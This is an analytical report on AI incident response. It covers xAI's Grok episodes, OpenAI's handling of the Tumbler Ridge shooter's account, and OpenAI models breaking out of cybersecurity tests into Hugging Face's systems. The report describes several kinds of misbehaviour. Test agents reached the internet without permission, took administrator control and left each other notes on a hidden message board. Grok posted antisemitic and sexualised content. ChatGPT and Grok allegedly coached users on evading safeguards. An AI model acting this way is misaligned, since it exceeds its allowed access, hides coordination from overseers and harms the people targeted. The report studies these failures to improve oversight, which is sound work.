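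Adler also recommended that companies give their chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and test whether they describe them honestly. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. Any company can test its own chatbot against that standard by asking it to report a conversation, as a distressed user might, and then checking whether the incident team received the report.

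## xAI's Grok: repeated harmful output in 2025 and 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three serious failures with its chatbot Grok in less than eight months. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. In July it praised Adolf Hitler. From late December it turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. After each of the first two failures, xAI stated a cause and announced preventive steps, so what happened next is a test of whether those steps were corrective actions, which stop a problem from recurring, or only corrections.

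Grok has a public account on X, the social network owned by the same company. A user who mentions the account in a post gets a reply that anyone can read. A harmful reply is therefore public as soon as Grok writes it, unlike ChatGPT's flattery, which reached one user at a time. Containment means removing old posts as well as stopping new ones. xAI also offers Grok through an app and a website, which a restriction on the X account does not affect.

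### May 2025: an unapproved instruction

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation of the first failure. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an "unauthorized modification" to the account's system prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed because Grok kept raising the subject in reply to innocuous questions. xAI published its explanation the following night, giving the time of the change but not of the repair.

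xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reports. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company also promised measures to stop employees changing the prompt without authorisation, and constant monitoring to catch what its automated systems missed. It added checks to its code review without specifying them, and it did not disclose who had changed the prompt or how.

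Calling the change an "unauthorised modification" does not explain why one person's edit could reach the public without anyone else approving it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. A second failure of the same kind within about three months suggests that xAI had undone the February edit without fixing what allowed it.

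### July 2025: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds Grok's account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the update brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok picked up extremist views from posts on X and repeated them. xAI disabled the account's replies after 16 hours.

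xAI had promised constant monitoring eight weeks earlier. Yet in its first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, the company wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it spot problems quickly. The monitors either missed the posts or could not stop them.

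xAI only partly contained the problem. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still talk to Grok privately while xAI had Grok's X account frozen. Those conversations were safe if the fault lay only in the code behind the account, but not if it lay in the language model. A team that does not yet know the cause should restrict every version that might have the fault, then reopen the ones that pass a test.

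Musk and xAI gave three different explanations. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, xAI apologised, blamed the code update and stressed that the update was independent of the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Musk wrote the same day that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

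All three may have contributed, but each calls for a different repair. Engineers with a saved copy of the faulty system could have separated their effects by giving it the same posts with and without the old instructions, then repeating the test with a different model. Removing the old instructions would be a good repair if the antisemitism stopped without them, but if some remained, the model would need work too.

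xAI announced that it had deleted the old code, restructured the whole system and published the new prompt. Deleting the code deals with those particular instructions. None of the three steps is a test that the next update must pass before it goes live. Publishing prompts, the most visible measure from May, had apparently given little protection, because the harmful instructions arrived through a different piece of code.

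### December 2025: sexualised images of real people

Months earlier, on 15 August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America had asked law enforcers to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. At the time, it was part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

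On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A stranger could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared edited pictures of this kind, including one of himself. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times).

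Their article includes two estimates of how many were sexualised, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models classified 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | Researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated |
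| What it counts | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this on 101 such images in a sample from a total that The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) puts at 4.6 million. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The center counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not every image would necessarily meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images", according to Sherwood News' *California AG launches probe into xAI and Grok over sexualized deepfakes*. His denial contradicts the estimate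 less than it seems to, because images did not have to show nudity to be counted.

### Restrictions that left gaps

Journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) quotes xAI as later describing an "isolated" lapse and "lapses in safeguards". Neither phrase identifies which safeguard failed or why.

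On 8 January (9 January according to some outlets), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still generate them, and The Star reports that some non-subscribers could too. Under O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, this was a restriction on users, although the danger came from a feature.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, announcing that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to DW, X also began blocking some image generation by location. These location blocks applied only where such images were illegal.

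xAI took 16 days from the feature's launch to block the harmful edits, although it evidently had a working off switch. In July, it had silenced the account completely within 16 hours. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, switching off image editing on 2 January, when at least one victim was already complaining, would have prevented about a million of these images before the paywall began.

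That victim was Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of a website for Muslim women. She alleges in a lawsuit that X did not promptly remove the images she reported, but hid them only from her. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) notes that her claims are unproven. If they are true, X's reporting process ended her complaint while the harm continued, and left her unable to check whether the images were gone.

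Outside tests showed that the January restrictions only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account then refused most requests for bikinis but still produced some images of people in other tight or revealing clothing, and that the app and website still made sexual content in private. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok with prompts, some of which explicitly warned that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle's *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

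With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. The reporters also chose the prompts, so the figures do not show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. But a filter that fails in most of a few dozen attempts is not ready to replace an off switch. Removal was also slow. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok was still hosting such images in June 2026.

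### Regulators and courts step in

RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Both of X's restrictions came within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes X's change of course after the paywall to pressure from European regulators, so informal pressure seems to have worked quickly.

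The formal case has been much slower. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left X as the only target, and announced that its researchers would audit Grok on X from their own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one concrete result: X closed a gap that let accounts without an age check see some pornography. This change had no direct link to the reports about Grok. As of the October update, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding on the images. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

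The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of a feature with a critical impact on its risk profile before deploying it. The investigation covers, among other questions, whether X did so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). None of the three annual risk reports X had produced assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

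In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, they accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the number of images but demanded assurances that the safeguards would last. Baltimore sued xAI in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue.

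By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The two states accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety. Oregon's attorney general also alleges that the company knowingly designed Grok without the necessary safeguards (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Both states want penalties and court orders against further violations. According to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), the penalties could reach $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

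X's safety team replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some users surely did, but a short request under a photo was enough in the first days of January, so circumvention cannot explain most of that wave. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators also allege that Grok itself advised users which words to avoid.

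More than a dozen individuals have also sued. The rulings in a proposed class action in California have been procedural. A federal judge let the women suing remain anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, and later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

xAI has also gone to court against people who complained. When Ashley St. Clair sued over images of herself, the company sued her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring disputes there, as KTVZ reports. Whatever the merits of that argument, a company that depends on users to notice harmful output has a strong reason not to frighten them away from reporting it.

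Lawmakers have begun to ban the feature itself. Minnesota banned AI nudify tools from 1 August 2026, and xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). An EU ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

### Whether the episodes share a cause

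Asking whether each specific control would have stopped all three failures is more informative than applying a label such as "poor safety culture", which is broad enough to make any three failures look alike.

| Control | May 2025 | July 2025 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person approves every change to Grok's instructions | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Only if the reviewer noticed the old instructions | No, because X launched the feature on purpose |
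| Each update must first pass a test on ordinary posts | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Probably | Only if the test included requests to undress people |
| Someone assesses likely misuse before launch | No | Perhaps, since X contains extremist posts | Yes, if that person could delay the launch |

The first two episodes seem to share a cause. xAI could change the instructions for Grok's public account without first testing how it would respond. Clause 10.2 of ISO 9001 requires an organisation to look for similar problems elsewhere. In May, that would have meant checking every route by which instructions reach Grok, including the code that failed in July. Testing each update on a few hundred ordinary posts before release would probably have exposed both faults, since Grok's bad answers were neither rare nor subtle.

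There is a reasonable case against this. In May, by xAI's account, someone deliberately evaded the rules, and a person who can evade a review may also be able to evade a test. The July update was an accident, but if Musk was right about the model, better control of updates would have removed the trigger and left the underlying tendency in place.

The shared explanation fits the images much less well. Grok did what users asked, through a feature that X had launched deliberately and Musk had publicised. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement, though he did not mention the images. Engineers could have followed a perfect update procedure and still released the feature. Preventing its release would have required someone with the authority to stop a popular launch. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

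A proper review in May or July could still have made the third episode much smaller. All three times, users noticed the harm before xAI acted, and in July and January the company left other versions of Grok running. xAI could have adopted a rule to suspend image editing everywhere within an hour of any credible report of a sexualised image of a child, until tests showed that the block worked. That rule could have ended the harm within days of the launch on 29 December, before most of the images existed, although it would not have stopped the launch itself.

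## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when to tell the police

Grok's harmful posts were public, so anyone who saw them could complain. In June 2025, OpenAI had to deal with private conversations in which a user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described gun violence to ChatGPT and might herself be a danger. OpenAI closed her account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and wounded more than two dozen other people before shooting herself. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that she also killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home that day.

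Telling the police about a user is an unusual kind of notification because the company reports a customer for what they might do, and it may be wrong. Such a referral is separate from the incident reports that some laws require companies to send to AI regulators.

### The decision in June 2025

Public knowledge of the decision comes from OpenAI, journalists and people suing the company. OpenAI's fullest account is a letter of 26 February 2026 from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) draws on interviews with people familiar with the matter. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describe the plaintiffs'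 further claims, which have not been proved in court.

| | OpenAI's account | Journalists' reports | Lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to human review | An automated system detected the account | The system flagged scenarios of gun violence that she described over several days | The same flag, after conversations involving gun violence |
| Who recommended telling the police | Not stated in the letter | Some of the dozen or so employees who debated the case | The Intelligence and Investigations Team |
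| Who decided | Not stated in the letter; OpenAI has since denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved | OpenAI's leaders | The global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, which overruled the investigators |
| Why they decided against it | Reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" | A spokeswoman gave the same reason | Concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation |

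OpenAI's letter and the Journal's report can both be true, because a company can conclude that a case falls below its threshold while some of its staff disagree. The dispute is over who made the final decision and what they considered. One complaint alleges that leaders rejected the recommendation twice. OpenAI denies that publicity, its valuation or a future stock market listing played any part in the decision.

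The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. Two months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) publicly described a process in which a small team of reviewers could ban accounts and OpenAI "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The post did not explain who settled disagreements. A written procedure could let the investigators' recommendation stand unless a named manager overrules it in writing, and that manager should have no responsibility for the company's public image.

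### What the threshold left out

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police required a risk that was both credible and imminent. The attack came eight months after the review. If "imminent" means within days, the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule was at fault. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers immediately, but a poor one for deciding whether to tell the police about someone at all, because they can use the months before a planned attack to find out whether the person owns guns.

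According to the Journal, police in Tumbler Ridge had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The conversations might have looked much more serious to someone who knew about those visits. This is a good argument for a lower threshold for referral, since a company can rarely see such facts. But the police had intervened before, so nobody can be sure a referral would have prevented the attack.

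Closing the account contained the problem on OpenAI's service but did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledges that the company found this account only after her name became public. An amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026 alleges that ChatGPT then advised her to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards, and that its last message to her, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", came on the day of the attack.

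OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked. But since OpenAI can count refusals after an attack, it could also count them as they happen and send an account to a human reviewer after, say, its twentieth refusal on a violent subject.

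### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, relays a Globe and Mail report in which the provincial premier's office described what happened. On 11 February, OpenAI employees met a government representative about opening an office in Canada. The next day, the company asked the province for a contact at the RCMP. The premier's office complained that OpenAI had not told the government it might hold evidence. In the letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. A company should find its police contacts during the preparation stage, and if it has users all over the world, it needs one for each country.

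The letter also described looser criteria for referrals to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a possible risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the account it had closed in June 2025.

She said the work with outside experts on these criteria took place "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its rule before February 2026, it could have checked its closed cases against the new criteria and might have found Van Rootselaar's while she was still planning. Altman agreed to such a review of flagged accounts after the shooting. Any company that lowers its reporting threshold should do the same review immediately, starting with accounts it has banned for violence.

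In April 2026, Altman apologised to the town in a letter to its local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, as Fortune (2026) reports. The premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the revised procedure:

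1. Automated systems search for signs of harm, using classifiers, lists of blocked terms and other tools.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer review.
3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account and looks for others belonging to the same person. The user can appeal.
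4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation under structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The revision kept the words "imminent and credible", so it mainly changed how much evidence reviewers need before they apply them. The post also replaced "may refer" with a plain statement that OpenAI notifies the police. It sets no time limit for any step and still does not identify who makes the final decision.

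OpenAI has published one figure on the results, more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including those numbers.

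OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of the violence referrals. Software can match a known image, and possessing one is usually a crime. A violent conversation may be a threat, a short story or someone venting, and somebody has to work out which.

### Why most referrals may be false alarms

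Very few chatbot users are planning an attack, so most people referred to the police may be harmless even if reviewers are careful. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in a month, and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated filter flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people, including novelists, gamers and employees who are furious with their boss. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged users is planning an attack.

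Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to refer. The table compares three rules they might follow.

| Rule | Planners referred (of the 90 flagged) | Harmless users referred (of the 100,000 flagged) | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 (50%) | 100 (0.1%) | 31% |
| Medium | 72 (80%) | 1,000 (1%) | 7% |
| Loose | 81 (90%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1.6% |

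Under the strict rule, nearly a third of the people referred to the police are planners, but 55 of the 100 planners are not referred, including ten the filter missed. The medium rule catches 27 more planners but also refers 900 more harmless people, or about 33 for each extra planner. The loose rule catches only nine more planners than the medium rule and refers another 4,000 harmless people, or about 444 for each extra planner. If the police investigate thousands of reports and find nothing in nearly all of them, they may respond slowly to a report about a real planner.

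Better information can improve the results without a change in the threshold. Suppose a second team reads the older conversations of the 1,072 people referred under the medium rule, clears 800 of the 1,000 harmless people, and keeps 70 of the 72 planners. The police then receive 270 names, and about one in four is a planner. OpenAI's deeper investigation stage could work like this, though the company has published no error rates for it.

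Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row of the table its 200 referrals resemble. The company could estimate its false alarms by asking the police what came of each referral. Missed threats are harder to count because dismissed cases have no outcome to check. Independent experts could review a random sample of dismissed cases, and the company could compare the names of known attackers with its closed accounts.

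### How much the reviewers can read

In the invented example, reviewers must read 100,090 conversations a month. At ten minutes each, that takes about 16,700 hours, the work of 104 full-time employees. A team of ten would read fewer than one in ten. If they read the conversations in order of arrival, most of those from the 90 planners would still be unread at the end of the month.

OpenAI called its review team small in August 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of its procedure gives the number of reviewers or how long a flagged conversation waits for review. Readers would learn more about the procedure from those two figures than from the number of referrals.

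As with the homework chatbot, a less sensitive filter would shorten the queue but miss more real threats. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use. It could do this by having people read a small random sample of the conversations the filter did not flag.

A shortage of reviewers cannot explain the June 2025 decision, however, because about a dozen employees discussed that one account. The problem may also extend beyond this case. Wells, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, later wrote that employees had raised alarms inside OpenAI about its failure to alert the police when users described plans for real violence.

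### The case for and against a lower threshold

The case for telling the police more often is that a mass shooting is irreversible, while most mistaken referrals do much less damage, though some do serious damage. A frightened or suicidal person may react badly to officers at the door, and others may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have persuaded them to get help. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes individuals and families. In August 2025, its policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

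A company also cannot control what happens after a referral. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. OpenAI cites the case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see whether he was answering a suggestion from the chatbot or following a story it had started, which is why a referral should include both sides of the conversation.

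Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that openness about how companies handle such cases is a better remedy than police reporting. Publishing the rules and error rates would let outsiders judge whether a reporting threshold is reasonable. But it would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI had to decide whether to report one person, whose case would still have fallen above or below any published threshold.

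The right threshold depends partly on how the police respond to a referral. Under the medium rule in the invented example, the company reports about 15 people to the police for every real planner. Many people would accept that if each person reported got a quiet visit from an officer and a mental health nurse, but far fewer would if each got an armed raid. A company should therefore find out how a country's police handle such reports before it sets a threshold there.

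Milder measures can cover cases below the threshold for telling the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), parents who have linked their account to their child's have, since July 2026, received an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a conversation in which a user fixates on seriously hurting someone, and that several such endings could lead to a temporary suspension. Of the two measures, only the parental alert involves another person, an adult who knows the child. After ChatGPT ends a conversation, the user may go elsewhere, as they may after a ban.

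### The lawsuits and the withheld documents

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026 and 30 more in September, according to the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, seeking compensation for the public cost of the attack and a court order to change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. The province argues in its filing that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. It sued in California because OpenAI made its decision there. OpenAI had already argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses are.

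In December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It says its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and notes that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any of the plaintiffs. OpenAI's revised rule no longer requires a user to discuss a target, so the company now holds itself to a stricter standard than the one it says the law imposes. This is consistent, because a company may choose to do more than the law demands. But as 정 points out, a company can still breach a legal duty in a case that falls below its own threshold. The court will hear the motion on 11 February 2027.

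정 also describes a paradox in which a company that searches for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks, because the company that searched knew about the threat. If courts punish only companies that knew, some may stop searching.

The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and the provincial privacy commissioner. In February, the commissioner's office asked for information about OpenAI's policies and practices and about ChatGPT's conversations with Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence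 a user's behaviour.

OpenAI also refused to give the conversations to the provincial government. After journalists reported on some of them in September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). On 3 December, a US federal judge ruled that most of the conversations could become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted.

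The conversations will help people judge how serious the warning signs were, but they cannot show who turned down the investigators, if anyone did. 정 recommends that companies record the grounds for each such decision and who approved it, in a form nobody can alter afterwards. If OpenAI kept such a record in June 2025, it could show whether leaders overruled their staff, and why.

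## Unauthorised access by models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their own models had entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI had to judge what a user might do, no customer was using the models, so nobody could complain about a bad answer. The companies depended on their own alarms, employees who noticed something odd, and the organisations whose systems the models had entered.

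One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, it announced a break-in without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests, although its staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

### Warnings that never reached the July response

On 26 August, OpenAI published its fullest account in a technical report and a shorter post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table lists the occasions when staff or monitoring tools detected something wrong.

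| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
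| 5 July | After a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed and rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

In its shorter post, OpenAI acknowledges that what the internal team saw in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. The technical report describes a second failed handover, which the post omits. On 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders of the 5 July response, which concerned the same service, did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

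Without that history, the July incident looked like a security hole in one piece of software, so staff closed it, withdrew the exposed credentials and told the software's developer. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet by another route. A leader who knew that agents had been getting out since May would have had good reason to keep testing paused until someone had examined the agents' behaviour as well as the software.

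The rebuild also deleted the message board from the live service. Staff had sensibly kept the old service's storage, which probably still held the messages, but someone needed to read them before the restart for the copy to be useful.

Neither document explains whether the team reported what it saw in May, or to whom. OpenAI notes that agents' behaviour can fall between the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. A researcher might see agents leaving each other notes as an interesting training result and miss the broken boundary that a security engineer would notice.

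A simple safeguard would have been to require staff to search a shared register of alerts for the name of the affected service before restarting anything. The team on 5 July would then have found the alert of 27 June. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

All three alerts came at a weekend, as did the first complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, though OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause.

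### How the two companies made the connection

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security signals from everyday noise helped detect it. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It then told the public, although it did not know which model was behind the attack and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected. This let users change their access tokens without waiting for those answers.

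Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Staff switched to an openly available model on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

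On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in with its own tests. After the alert on 19 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July and learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

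The two companies made the connection less than a day after comparing evidence. A company that tests agents on hacking tasks should therefore check its own test logs whenever it hears of a break-in by an unidentified AI agent. If OpenAI had done so on 16 July, it might have stopped its agents before they gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on 19 July.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and called its findings preliminary. In an update a week later, it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The disclosure did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

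Stopping every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down. They later found another saved version, which they shut down on 29 July. Without a list of where each model is running, a company cannot be sure it has contained an incident.

### Pausing unless staff can rule out danger

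On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that tests stop by default after its most serious alerts.

1. Monitoring software reads an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its actions. It looks for signs such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security.
2. The system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes of the concerning activity coming to light.
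3. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They can end the experiment immediately.
4. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth rule requires a pause when there is uncertainty. The on-call staff in June had confirmed that the scanning was real, so they would have had to pause the test if the system had rated the alert as severe. The decision to pause therefore depends partly on the severity rating, and in August OpenAI was still writing the framework that would define severity levels.

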